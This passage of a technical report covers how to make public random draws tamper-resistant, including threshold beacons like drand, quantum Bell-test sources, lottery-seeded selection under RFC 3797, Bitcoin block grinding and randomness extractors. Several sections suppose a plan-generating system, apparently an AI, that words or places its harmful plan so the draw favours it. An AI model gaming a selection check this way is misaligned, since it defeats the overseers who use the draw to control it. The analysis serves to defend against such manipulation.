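drand uses Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) signatures. Cloudflare's documentation explains how the members make one together. The software hashes the round number to a point H on the curve, and each member multiplies H by their share. In the example, member 1 publishes 5H and member 2 publishes 2H. Anyone can combine these partial signatures:

2 × 5H − 2H = 8H.

If members 2 and 3 sign instead, the partial signatures are 2H and 10H, and the formula for their positions gives

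3 × 2H − 2 × 10H = −14H.

In this example, multipliers that differ by a multiple of 11 give the same point, so −14H equals 8H. Both pairs get the signature the private key would have produced, without anyone computing the key. The coefficients 2 and −1, or 3 and −2, come from Lagrange interpolation, which here finds the height of a line at x = 0 from two other points on it.

Checking the signature requires a pairing, a function e that combines two points so that

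e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

Using only the signature, the round number and the public key, the verifier checks that e(8H, G) equals e(H, 8G). Both sides equal e(H, G)^8. A similar check on each partial signature catches members who send a wrong one. According to *Drand Quicknet Verification*, the finished pulse consists of the signature, its hash and the round number. The hash, usually 32 bytes long, is the random value.

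Only one signature is valid for each round, so members can't try different signatures to get a result they prefer. Withholding a partial signature doesn't change the result, as long as enough other members sign. This is a large advantage over Ethereum's RANDAO, where one missing contribution changes the final value.

drand launched a network called quicknet on 16 October 2023. It produces a value every three seconds, or 28,800 a day. The short interval suits applications that can't wait, but someone who can pick any round from the past hour has 1,200 values to choose from, compared with 60 from NIST.

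### Who could predict drand

Members who together hold a threshold of shares can work out the group key and compute the value of every future round. Because quicknet signs only the round number, they could compute the value for a round five years away without computing the ones before it. They couldn't change any value, but a generator that knew the value in advance could word its plans so that a harmful plan won, and every signature would still be valid. *future drand*, a project that makes drand values available to smart contracts, lists among its security assumptions that members don't collude in this way.

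According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, the League has 15 member organisations. drand's *Security Model* requires a threshold above half of the nodes (the computers that hold shares). If each organisation runs one node, at least eight must cooperate to sign. With a threshold of eight, any eight members could predict the values by cooperating, or stop the beacon by refusing to sign. Raising the threshold to 12 would make prediction harder, but then four members could stop the beacon.

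The members periodically replace their shares without changing the group key, a process called resharing. An attacker who steals four shares before a resharing and four after it can't combine the two sets. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* is part of a plan to hold one such ceremony in each quarter of 2026.

However, old shares from the same period can still reveal the key when combined. In the three-member example, anyone who obtains the old shares 5 and 2 can compute the key 8, no matter how often the group has reshared since. Members, including those who have left, therefore have to delete their old shares, but outsiders can't confirm that they have.

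During key generation, a dishonest minority can influence which key the group gets. drand's developers believe this doesn't bias the random values, because the minority doesn't know the private key and can't predict the values that key will produce. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved this for their exact combination of methods.

*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a software fault that could have let one member defeat all these thresholds. A version released in June 2024 let members send administrative commands to each other's nodes. A dishonest member could have repeatedly ordered resharings, accepted them on the other members' behalf, expelled nodes and lowered the threshold until it could recover the group key alone. StorSwift, a member writing its own version of the software, reported the fault on 18 February 2025, and the developers released a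 fix the next day. McClurg says nobody exploited it on any major network, because many people would have noticed the expulsions.

The developers had reviewed every line, and auditors had checked the changes to the cryptography. The fault was in how the nodes accepted commands. Fifteen organisations that run the same software can therefore share a single point of failure. A second, independently written version would reduce this risk.

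The League's management has also changed. In July 2025, Randamu's *Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya Joins League of Entropy* (2025) described the company as the steward of drand and the League. Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* now gives that role to a non-governmental Swiss association in Zug. The 2026 maintenance plan is part of a grant programme connected with Filecoin, a storage network that uses drand to choose who adds each block. McClurg wrote in 2025 that the project hadn't been able to fund rewards for people who report security faults.

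### CURBy's quantum source

A dishonest operator can claim to use a hardware generator while using a predictable program. CURBy starts with a Bell test, a physical experiment whose results can show that nobody fixed them in advance.

A simple version of the test is a game for two players who can't communicate. A referee sends each player a random bit, and each replies with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. Players who decide their answers in advance win at most 75% of the time. Players can win about 85% of the time by basing their answers on measurements of entangled particles, which are linked in a way that no prearranged answers can reproduce. Players who reliably beat 75% without communicating therefore can't have fixed all their answers beforehand.

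*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at NIST's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, that sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. At each station, a random number generator chooses between two measurement settings. The equipment records each result before light could carry the other station's setting to it, so neither result can depend on the other station's setting unless something travels faster than light.

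A run consists of 15 million trials and takes about a minute. On average, the experiment needed 10.8 seconds to collect the required 820 bits of min-entropy, or about 3,300 trials per bit. An extractor, which needs an independent random value as input, then turns the uneven record of trials into 512 nearly uniform bits.

The Bell test protects only the measurements. Someone could still swap the data afterwards or try several ways of processing them, so CURBy divides the work:

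1. The University of Colorado publishes a request that fixes the statistical test before the experiment begins.
2. NIST runs the trials, sends the data privately to Colorado and publishes a hash of them.
3. Colorado checks that the data contain enough min-entropy and commits publicly to using the next drand value in the extractor.
4. When that value appears, Colorado computes the 512 bits and publishes them.

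The parties record these steps in separate hash chains. A protocol called Twine links the chains by including hashes from one in the blocks of another. If a Colorado block contains the hash of a NIST block, the NIST block must have existed first. NIST could alter its data unnoticed only by rewriting its own chain and every chain that refers to it.

These records show that the data came before the drand value, but they can't prove that the data came from photons, because a dishonest laboratory could write a program that produces convincing Bell-test results. NIST's project page describes the assurance from such experiments as internal, meaning it convinces the people who operate the equipment. Outsiders still have to trust the laboratory's detectors, clocks and computers. Even if NIST faked the data, the later drand value should still stop it from knowing the output in advance.

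In the first 40 days, Kavuri and colleagues completed the protocol in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. Most of the 20 failures came from software errors while recording the measurements. Nobody could know the output at that stage or use those failures to reject an unwelcome result. A failure after the drand value appeared would be more suspicious, and the public chain would show that Colorado had already committed to using that value.

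The table compares the three beacons, assuming that drand's members don't conspire except where it says so:

| Beacon | New values | Who could know a value early | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Every minute | NIST | NIST, by grinding or withholding |
| drand's quicknet | Every 3 seconds | Members with a threshold of shares | Nobody, but enough members could delay it |
| CURBy | About 186 a day | Either laboratory, after drand's value appears | Either laboratory, by abandoning a run |

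### Late and missing values

CURBy's detectors work only at very low temperatures, and the cooling equipment must pause for about seven hours every day. During normal operation, 95% of pulses took between 207 and 328 seconds. A request made during the pause can take seven hours, so a grid operator that needs a plan by noon should schedule the draw around the pause.

drand's test networks stopped for about 45 minutes on 21 February 2024, before a planned software upgrade. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, says that the production network had been available 100% of the time. That is a good record, but a large enough attack could still stop the beacon by cutting off so many nodes that fewer than a threshold remain.

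In a subtler attack, someone inside the League could compute the random value before anyone else and decide when to release it. Suppose there are 15 nodes, the threshold is eight, and the attacker controls one node and knocks seven others offline. The remaining seven honest nodes send out their partial signatures, but only the attacker has the eighth needed to compute the value.

The attacker can't change the value, because the round still has only one valid signature. But if the grid operator's rule is to use the next round whenever a value is late, the attacker can look at the result and force a new draw by waiting. The rule should instead be to wait for the original round, which the members can still sign when their nodes are back. Missing NIST pulses are harder to handle, because NIST never publishes them later. If the rule is to use the next pulse, a corrupt operator gets another draw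 for every gap, though several gaps in a row would attract attention.

Even without an attack, someone who watches the network closely may see a threshold of partial signatures slightly before everyone else. drand's developers estimate this head start to be at most half the round-trip time of the slowest link. Closing the candidate set several seconds before the round makes the head start useless to the generator.

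### If the cryptography fails

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break BLS signatures, as well as the elliptic-curve VRFs in RFC 9381, because it could quickly find the multiplier that relates two points on the curve. It could derive drand's private key from its public key and compute every future value without any member's help.

A large quantum computer could also break the RSA signatures that NIST's beacon uses. An attacker could then forge pulses, but still couldn't predict the output of NIST's hardware generators. CURBy's measurements also come from a physical process, so outsiders couldn't predict them even if they knew drand's next value. For all three beacons, breaking the cryptography later wouldn't help anyone rig a finished draw, although it could make forged records of old draws more convincing to people who hadn't kept copies.

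On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the announcement doesn't show whether BLS signatures or any beacon are affected. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

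Three days earlier, eight companies had backed the US government's call to adopt those standards sooner. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists Cloudflare, a founder of the League, as one of the eight.

drand can't simply replace BLS with one of the new standards. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, accepts many valid signatures on the same message, so it would open the beacon to grinding, as ECDSA would. drand needs a replacement that produces one value per round and lets a group share the key. Cloudflare's documentation, updated in April 2026, still lists post-quantum randomness as something to investigate.

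A change of scheme would also affect everyone who has built drand's current public key into their software. *future drand* warns that its contracts will stop working if drand moves or shuts down, and that users will then need a new version. The grid operator should therefore name a replacement beacon in its published rules, before anyone knows which plan the replacement would select.

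## Seeding a draw from future public data

Instead of using a beacon, the grid operator can also take its seed from an event that will happen anyway, such as a lottery draw, the close of a stock market or a future Bitcoin block. Before the event, the operator publishes which event it will use and the rule for turning the result into a seed. Anyone can then look up the result and repeat the calculation. This needs no special service, and outsiders with money at stake already watch the result.

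### RFC 3797

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, fills ten seats on its nominating committee by lot each year. The committee nominates people for the IETF's leadership, so even a suspicion of favouritism would be damaging. In the early years a member of the clergy drew names from a container, and once the chair's spouse did it. An algorithm took over in 1997. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, set out the current procedure, better known as RFC 3797:

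1. The chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and allows time for disputes about it.
2. The chair announces the algorithm and the future sources of randomness, preferably government-run lotteries.
3. When the results are out, the chair sorts each source's numbers from smallest to largest, puts a full stop after each number and a slash after each source, and joins everything into one line of text.
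4. A program hashes this line together with a counter and divides the hash by the number of volunteers, P. The remainder plus one is the position of the first person selected. The program removes that person, raises the counter by one, hashes again, divides by P − 1, and so on.

The format must be fixed because some websites list lottery numbers in the order drawn and others in numerical order. Two people who typed in the same numbers in different orders would get unrelated committees.

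The body that assigns internet identifiers also used this method in February 2003 to choose "xn--", the prefix for domain names in scripts such as Chinese and Arabic. People could not register valuable names early because they did not know the prefix.

### The 2026 draw and earlier corrections

In July 2026 the IETF chose ten people from 168 volunteers. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, with draws from 8 to 11 July. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the results and every hash. The Western Australian numbers, for example, were 12, 37, 6, 28, 24 and 25, which became "6.12.24.25.28.37./" in the line of text. The first hash left a remainder of 20 when divided by 168, so volunteer 21 got the first seat.

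The program had to pick 13 people to fill the ten seats. Only two members may come from the same employer, and five of the 13 worked for Huawei, so the chair skipped the last three of those five. Nobody challenged the first-round result.

In 2025 the chair initially announced some lottery draws that would take place before the deadline for disputing the list of volunteers. After objections, IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all four draws to after the deadline. IETF (2021) had made a similar correction but moved only one draw, leaving two before the deadline and two after. That was enough because nobody could compute the committee's membership until the last two results came out.

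The order matters because adding one name to the list changes P and therefore nearly every selection. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) said that a valid complaint about a missing name would force the chair to choose new sources if it arrived after the first lottery results. A volunteer who noticed the omission early could wait for the results and complain only if they disliked the committee, which would give them one bit of influence. Under Eastlake's stricter rule, the chair rejects late complaints automatically, lists people whose eligibility is doubtful, and skips any who turn out to be ineligible.

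Skipping people also has a weakness, because the full order is public and someone who declines a seat knows who will get it. Eastlake's draft revision of RFC 3797 (2024) suggests redrawing such seats with a secret value that the chair has fixed beforehand in a chain of hashes, like the hash onion in Ethereum's early plans. The draft also replaces MD5, the RFC's hash function, with one based on SHA-256. People can now easily make two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but this doesn't help anyone who can't choose the lottery numbers. The draft has expired and the 2026 draw still used MD5, but a new system should use SHA-256.

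### How many bits a lottery supplies

A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has

C(49, 6) = 13,983,816

possible results, which gives log₂ 13,983,816, or about 23.7 bits. Choosing 10 people from 100 can turn out in C(100, 10), or about 17.3 trillion, ways, which takes 44 bits. A single lottery could therefore produce at most one in every 1.2 million possible committees. Two independent lotteries give 47.5 bits, which is enough.

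Despite the shortage, everyone's chance of selection is within about 0.03 percentage points of 10% if a good hash turns each of the 14 million results into a committee. RFC 3797 considers 40 bits adequate for any committee the IETF is likely to need.

Choosing 10 people from 168 takes 51.7 bits of randomness. The US Powerball lottery draws five numbers from 69 and one from 26, which gives 28.1 bits. (Eastlake's draft gives a figure of about 30.) Sorting all six numbers together hides which one was the Powerball, which loses up to log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. After similar deductions for the European and New Zealand lotteries, the three supplied at least 72 bits in 2026, not counting the fourth.

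Choosing one grid plan from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of randomness, but a source that supplies barely enough can be exploited if the rule hashes the result. A four-digit daily lottery has 10,000 possible results, so each plan's position should win on about ten of them on average. By chance, the most favored position will typically win on about 22. A generator that knows the rule can compute all 10,000 outcomes in advance and put its harmful plan in that position, which raises the plan's chance of being chosen from 0.1% to about 0.22%. With a 6-of-49 lottery, the most favored position has a chance of only about 0.103%.

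### Lotteries and dice

Insiders such as Eddie Tipton have rigged lotteries. Eastlake argues that anyone who rigged one would almost certainly be after the prize money, not a seat on an IETF committee. That is reasonable for the IETF, but a harmful grid plan might be worth more to someone than a jackpot. Using lotteries in several countries helps, because a person who can predict one still doesn't know the others.

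The last result to come out needs the most protection from tampering. Suppose the grid operator uses three lottery draws on Friday and the score of a football match on Saturday. By Saturday morning anyone can work out which plan each likely score would select, and a bribed goalkeeper can let in a goal to change the selection. Eastlake therefore recommends that the last source be a large lottery.

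The operator can also create a public event by rolling dice. In 2006, Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed this for election audits, in which officials check the machine count by recounting a random sample of ballots by hand. Officials must publish the machine totals before the roll, or a cheat could wait and change only the totals that nobody was going to check. Three ten-sided dice can pick one of 1,000 audit plans, and 20 rolls of one die give a 66-bit seed.

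A loaded die costs little, and a skilled cheat may not need one. Pierrot and Wesolowski note in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy* that a skilled conjurer can fool a crowd while tossing a coin. But a cheat at a draw has to act in front of people who want to catch them. If two rivals roll at the same moment and keep the last digit of the sum, one honest party is enough to make the result random, as in commit-reveal. People watching a recording can't inspect the dice, so dice work best when every interested party can send someone to the draw.

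### Share prices

Clark and Hengartner (2010), in *On the Use of Financial Data as a Random Beacon*, studied closing share prices, which two binding elections had used to choose what to audit. They fitted a standard model of random price movements to past prices and used it to simulate many closing prices. Each share in the Dow Jones index of large US companies gave 6 to 9 bits of randomness a day. At 6 bits each, eight shares would supply the 44 bits needed to choose 10 people from 100 if their prices moved independently. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so more shares would be needed.

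These estimates describe someone who watches the market and tries to guess the result, but a trader can also move the price. If the seed is a hash of the closing prices, changing one price by a cent gives a new draw. A trader who can choose among eight closing prices for one share, after all the others are final, can therefore pick from eight draws, which is 3 bits of influence.

A delay function makes this harder, because the trader can no longer compute the result of each price in the last few seconds. They have to compute some results beforehand and then push the market to one of those exact sets of prices. Landis and Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker*, estimated the cost of such an attack on the S&P 100, an index of 100 large US companies. Even under assumptions that favoured the attacker, the attack required billions of dollars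 in capital and lost millions on the trades. This is good evidence that a broad index combined with a delay is expensive to manipulate, but it is little evidence about a few shares with no delay. The estimate also doesn't cover an exchange employee who can alter the published figures without trading.

### What a Bitcoin miner has to give up

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block by hashing slightly different versions of it until one has a hash below a target. The network takes about ten minutes to find one. Bonneau's *Bitcoin as a source of verifiable public randomness* estimates that each block yields 64 bits of min-entropy and that manipulating it would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more.

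A miner can't cheaply try many valid blocks, because finding each one takes as much work as earning a reward. But a miner who finds a block that selects the wrong plan can discard it. Let R be the reward for a block, V the amount the miner gains if a plan they like wins, and μ the share of plans they like. Discarding the block costs R. The next valid block, whoever finds it, selects a plan they like with probability μ, which is worth μV on average. Discarding therefore pays if

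μV > R, or V > R/μ.

The reward started at 50 bitcoins and halves every 210,000 blocks. After four halvings it is 3.125 bitcoins. At a round price of $100,000 per bitcoin, and ignoring transaction fees, R is $312,500. The thresholds below rise and fall with the price:

| Plans the miner likes | μ | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.001 | $312.5 million |
| Half of them | 0.5 | $625,000 |
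| All but one | 0.999 | $312,813 |

Getting one particular plan selected therefore costs about 1,000 times as much as avoiding one. A miner who would gain $10 million from a harmful plan has no reason to try this. But a power company that mines bitcoin and would lose $1 million under plan 417 has a good reason to discard a block that selects it.

These thresholds assume that the miner wants money. A miner who ignores the cost is limited by their share α of the network's computing power. If P is their chance of getting a plan they like, each valid block either selects one, with probability μ, or is a bad block of their own that they discard, with probability α(1 − μ), after which they are back where they started. So P = μ + α(1 − μ)P, which gives

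P = μ/(1 − α(1 − μ)).

Pierrot and Wesolowski derived this formula and applied it to a miner with a quarter of the network's computing power, a share they considered realistic. Such a miner can raise a 50% chance to 57% and loses a seventh of a block's reward on average, or about $45,000 at the figures above. If the draw picks one of 1,000 plans, the miner can raise a chosen plan's chance only from 0.1% to 0.133%.

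The same miner can improve their odds by secretly mining a replacement when someone else publishes an unwelcome block. If they extend the replacement faster than everyone else extends the original, the network switches to their version. When users wait for six more blocks before accepting the result, this strategy raises the miner's chance from 50% to about 60% and costs about one full reward. If the miner knows a day ahead which block will count, they can try to build a secret lead, which raises their chance to 74%. The operator should therefore close the candidate set first, then name a block that is only a short time away.

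In an earlier analysis, Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder (2015) assumed that the attacker could pay any miner to suppress a block. If every miner cooperates, α is 1 and the attacker always succeeds. But to get a plan that only one block in 1,000 would select, the attacker would have to suppress 999 blocks on average. Bitcoin would add no blocks for about a week, which everyone would notice.

### Late, revised and ambiguous data

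Most failures in practice have been clerical. In July 2017 the nominating committee's chair, Peter Yee, had the lottery results but was still waiting for the US national debt figure, perhaps because of the 4 July holiday. In emails quoted by Sarikaya (2017), he proposed using the latest available figure if the right one hadn't appeared by the next day. Michael StJohns, who had chaired the first draw by algorithm 20 years earlier, objected to mixing data that people already knew with data chosen later. He wanted a new date and new sources, with a substitute named in advance.

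The objection is sound, because a dishonest chair could have computed the committee from the old debt figure and waited for the new one if the result was unwelcome. RFC 3797 warns that announcing new sources at this stage can look suspicious too, and advises the chair to make a reasonable choice and rely on people's trust. An AI developer that runs its own draw can't count on that trust, so it needs to publish the substitute source beforehand.

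Financial data cause most of these problems. Companies merge or split their shares, exchanges suspend trading, and a volume once reported in thousands may be reported in hundreds. *OT*, a 2011 post on a computing mailing list, reports that Yahoo and Google often gave different digits for the same day's S&P 500 index. *Randomness sources for the IETF 2018-2019 Nomcom Selection* (Mansfield, 2018) again used debt figures and specified the last eight digits, without commas or full stops. A rule for revised figures should also include which website counts and when someone will save a copy.

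The list of candidates can be ambiguous as well. RIPE, a European forum for network operators, used RFC 3797 in December 2024 and received one form so close to the deadline that the chair had to decide which time zone applied. The chair published the list on 10 December, and the first of the three lottery draws took place on 14 December (RIPE, 2024), so the results couldn't have influenced the decision.

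An operator who leaves such details open can grind without tampering with any of the sources. Suppose it announces only that it will use "national lottery results", and four lotteries draw that weekend. It can use one or more of the four in any order, which gives it 64 possible seeds, or 6 bits of influence. If it can also decide whether to sort the numbers and whether to include the bonus balls, it has up to 256 possible seeds. Its chance of getting one particular plan out of 1,000 is then about 23%, even if every lottery was fair and every number it used is correct.

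## Extracting fair randomness from partly controlled sources

A trader who can nudge a share price, or a miner who can discard a block, partly controls any random value derived from those prices or blocks. An extractor is a function that turns such a value into a shorter, nearly uniform one. Whether an extractor can work depends on what kind of control a cheat has and what the cheat knows when using that control.

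### A biased coin

In the early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way to get fair bits from a coin that favours one side. NIST's *unbiased coin flipping algorithm* (2022) describes flipping the coin in successive pairs. Heads then tails gives 1, tails then heads gives 0, and two matching flips give no bit. For example, HH TH HH HT HH HT gives the bits 0, 1, 1.

If heads has probability p, then HT and TH each have probability p(1 − p), so the bits are fair even if nobody knows p. The method wastes many flips, though. A coin that lands heads three times in four gives one bit for every 5.3 flips on average.

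The flips also have to be independent. Suppose a faulty coin-tossing machine makes each flip differ from the previous one 90% of the time. After an HT pair, the next pair is then usually HT too, and each output bit matches the one before it with probability 5/6. Ten output bits are all zeros 9.7% of the time instead of 0.1%, so a generator could exploit the fault by putting its harmful plan in position 0.

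Deliberate interference can make the method's output more biased than a single flip. Suppose someone can set the chance of heads anywhere from 40% to 60% before each flip, after seeing the earlier flips. To make a 1 more likely, they favour heads on the first flip and tails on the second. HT then has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and TH has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the output is 1 about 69% of the time. With a single flip, they could get a 1 only 60% of the time.

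### The Santha–Vazirani limit

Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani studied this kind of interference in 1986. In their model, an adversary sees all the earlier bits and then sets the probability that the next bit is 1, anywhere from (1 − δ)/2 to (1 + δ)/2. The coin above has δ = 0.2. They proved that for any fixed function that turns n of these bits into one, the adversary can make one of the two outputs occur with probability at least (1 + δ)/2. Windows on Theory's *Correlations and Bias in Deterministic Extraction* (2012) notes that no such function therefore does better than using the first bit and ignoring the rest.

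Windows on Theory's *No Deterministic Extraction from Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2012) gives a simpler proof that makes some strings slightly more likely than others. Any function f has the same output, say 1, on at least half of the 2^n possible strings. Choose 2^(n−1) of the strings with output 1, and give each of them probability (1 + δ)/2^n and every other string probability (1 − δ)/2^n. The probabilities add up to 1, and f outputs 1 with probability at least (1 + δ)/2.

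The adversary also stays within the limits for each bit. Whatever the earlier bits were, equally many strings continue with a 1 as with a 0, and no string is more than (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times as likely as another. Neither value of the next bit is therefore more than (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times as likely as the other, which is the maximum ratio the limits allow.

Using more bits doesn't help. If the operator takes the XOR of 101 bits, the adversary can wait for the last bit and bias it to get the preferred result 60% of the time. Taking the majority instead lets the adversary push every bit the same way and succeed about 98% of the time. The theorem also covers SHA-256 because it is a fixed function.

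Gavinsky and Pudlák (2019), in *Santha-Vazirani sources, deterministic condensers and very strong extractors*, prove a version that applies to a draw from a list. If a harmful plan wins on a fraction μ of all strings, the adversary can make it win with probability at least

((1 + δ)/2)^(log₂(1/μ)).

At each step, the adversary favours whichever bit keeps more winning strings possible. For one plan in 1,000 and δ = 0.2, this raises the plan's chance of selection from 0.1% to at least 0.6%, whatever fixed rule the operator uses to turn the bits into a position.

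That result is about sources of bits, but *Deterministic Randomness Extraction from Generalized and Distributed Santha-Vazirani Sources* (2014) shows that a fixed function can extract fair randomness from some sources with more than two possible values. For example, suppose an adversary chooses among several loaded dice before each roll, but every die is as likely to show a 1 as a 2. Whether a 1 or a 2 comes up first is then a fair bit.

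### Seeded extractors

The adversary in these examples knows the function in advance. A seeded extractor instead picks the function at random from a large family. The random value used to pick it is called the extractor's seed, which is different from the seed of the draw.

In a suitable family, the outputs for any two different inputs are uniform and independent, which is the condition that Fischer's filter needed. Suppose the source has min-entropy of at least k bits and the functions output m bits. According to the leftover hash lemma, no event's probability then differs from its value in a perfectly fair draw by more than

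½ × 2^(−(k − m)/2).

This holds even for events that depend on the extractor's seed as well as the output, so the operator can publish that seed afterwards.

The proof bounds the probability that two independent values from the source give the same output when the same randomly chosen function is applied to both. The values are equal with probability at most 2^−k. If they differ, their outputs match with probability 2^−m, so the total probability of a match is at most 2^−m + 2^−k. Perfectly uniform outputs would match with probability 2^−m, and a distribution whose match probability is only slightly higher must be close to uniform.

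A coin that lands heads three times in four gives 53.1 bits of min-entropy over 128 flips. Extracting the 10 bits needed to choose among about 1,000 plans gives an error of at most 1 in 6 million, so a harmful plan's chance of being chosen rises from 0.1% to at most 0.10002%. The lemma also works against the adversary who can set each flip's chance of heads between 40% and 60%. Each of those flips has at least 0.737 bits of min-entropy, so 522 of them are enough to extract a 256-bit seed with an error of about 2^−65.

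The extractor's seed must itself be uniform and independent of the source, so the grid operator needs one fair random value to produce another. An adversary who learns the seed while they can still influence the source faces a fixed function again and can try to bias its output.

Many computations don't need a randomly chosen seed, because some extractors use seeds so short that a computer can try them all and take the most common answer. But in a draw, each seed may select a different plan, and someone would have to choose among them. CURBy avoids this by taking the extractor's seed from drand after the laboratory has committed to its data.

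### Two-source extractors

A two-source extractor can work with two imperfectly random inputs, but they must be independent of each other. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) uses one that multiplies two strings bit by bit, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even. For 1011 and 1101, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the first output bit is 0. Shifting the second string one place to the right gives 0110. The products are now 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the second output bit is 1.

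If the strings have n bits each and min-entropies of at least k₁ and k₂, the error for m output bits is at most

2^(−(k₁ + k₂ − n − 2m)/2).

Two independent strings of 1,000 bits from the 40%-to-60% coin each have at least 737 bits of min-entropy, so together they yield 128 bits with an error of about 2^−109.

The guarantee fails if the sources are not independent. If the first string contains at least one 1, exactly half of all possible second strings make the first output bit 0. Someone who sees the first string can pick the second at random from that half. The second string then has n − 1 bits of min-entropy, almost the maximum, but the first output bit is always 0.

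### The Swiss experiment

Kulikov and colleagues, a team led from ETH Zurich, used this extractor to turn slightly predictable bits into nearly perfect ones. The final paper, *Experimental randomness amplification*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Publications* page. The experiment adds fresh randomness from quantum measurements instead of only processing the bits it starts with, so it doesn't contradict Santha and Vazirani.

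Like CURBy, it relies on a Bell test. The researchers put two superconducting chips in separate refrigerators 30 metres apart, cooled them to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero and linked them with a cold metal tube. In each trial they entangled the chips and used two commercial random number generators to choose how to measure them. Each trial finished within 106.7 nanoseconds of the start of that choice, less than the 109.8 nanoseconds light would have needed to carry one side's choice to the other side's measurement. The team ran 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours.

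An ordinary Bell test assumes that the choices of measurement are perfectly random. Kulikov and colleagues used a stricter test that allows for some predictability. They assumed that, for someone who knew every earlier bit, the probability that the next bit is 1 would always be between 49.25% and 50.75%, which is δ = 0.015 in the Santha–Vazirani model. When the results passed the test, the extractor combined them with more bits from the generators to produce 20,431,465 bits with an error of at most 10^−12.

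The manufacturer puts the generators' excess predictability below 0.001%, so the assumption leaves a wide margin for ordinary faults. The margin for sabotage is small, since the coin that an adversary can set between 40% and 60% is far outside the permitted range. The proof also assumes that the quantum device doesn't leak its results or influence the generators, and that the computers record the data faithfully. It covers only a single run, so an operator could repeat the experiment and publish the output they liked best.

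### Voting on a random bit

The operator can ask many people for random bits instead of improving one source, and hope that most of them are honest. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced a model of this in 1985, in which the corrupt participants choose their bits after seeing those of the honest participants.

Suppose 101 organisations take part and the majority decides. A single corrupt organisation changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens 8% of the time, so it gets the result it wants 54% of the time instead of 50%. A coalition of 11 succeeds about 88% of the time, and a coalition of 21 about 99%. In larger groups, the coalition needed for a given success rate grows only with the square root of the number of participants. Among 10,001 participants, 100 corrupt ones succeed 84% of the time.

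Commitments don't protect a majority vote, because a coalition that wants a 1 will vote 1 whatever the others do.

Other voting rules resist larger coalitions. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (2015) describes a rule by Ben-Or and Linial that withstands about n^0.63 corrupt participants out of n, and a later one by Miklós Ajtai and Linial that withstands about n/(log n)². But Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that if everyone sends one bit in a single round, some coalition of about n/log n participants can bias the result, whatever the rule. So the share of participants that a cheat needs shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

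More rounds help if the cheat must choose the coalition in advance. The participants can first elect a leader at random and let the leader flip the coin, and good protocols of this kind withstand coalitions of almost half the group. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) proves that with n participants who each send one bit per round, withstanding a coalition of even 1% takes at least about log\* n rounds. Log\* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of n to reach 1. It grows extremely slowly and is only 4 for 65,536 participants.

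One-round protocols can also output many random bits at once. With n participants and an m-bit output, the best of these protocols withstand n/m corrupt participants, up to a constant factor. A group of a few thousand that generates a 256-bit seed this way could therefore fail if around one participant in 256 is corrupt.

Electing a leader does not protect against an adversary who can corrupt the winner after the election. Haitner and Karidi-Heller prove in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) that an adversary who chooses targets as the protocol unfolds can almost always force one of the two results by corrupting about √n of the n participants, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of rounds. This confirmed a conjecture Ben-Or and Linial made 35 years earlier, and it means that no protocol does much better than a majority vote against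 this adversary.

The attack in their proof tracks how much each message could change the expected result. The adversary is more likely to corrupt a sender whose message could change it a lot, and even then only makes favourable messages more likely instead of dictating one. An adversary can also bias a result just by blocking messages. *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (2022) cites James Aspnes's result that, when n coins are flipped one after another, someone who can suppress about √n of them after seeing how they landed can bias any function of the rest.

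All these limits assume an adversary with unlimited computing power, who could break any commitment. Against a real adversary, commitments let a procedure rely on a single honest source.

### Combining sources by XOR or hashing

Let G be the value from one good source, uniform over all n-bit strings, and let B be the XOR of everyone else's contributions. The seed is G ⊕ B. If the others fixed B without knowing anything about G, the probability of any particular seed s is

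Σ P(B = b) × P(G = s ⊕ b) = Σ P(B = b) × 2^−n = 2^−n,

where the sums run over every possible b. The seed is therefore uniform, as in commit-reveal with one honest participant. But this calculation multiplies the probabilities of B and G, which is valid only if they are independent. One good source is enough only if everyone else fixes their contributions before they can learn its value.

XOR also fails when one source copies another. If two websites both republish drand's latest value and the operator XORs the two copies, the result is always zero. Hashing the values together in a fixed order avoids this and works for values of different lengths, such as a lottery result and a beacon value.

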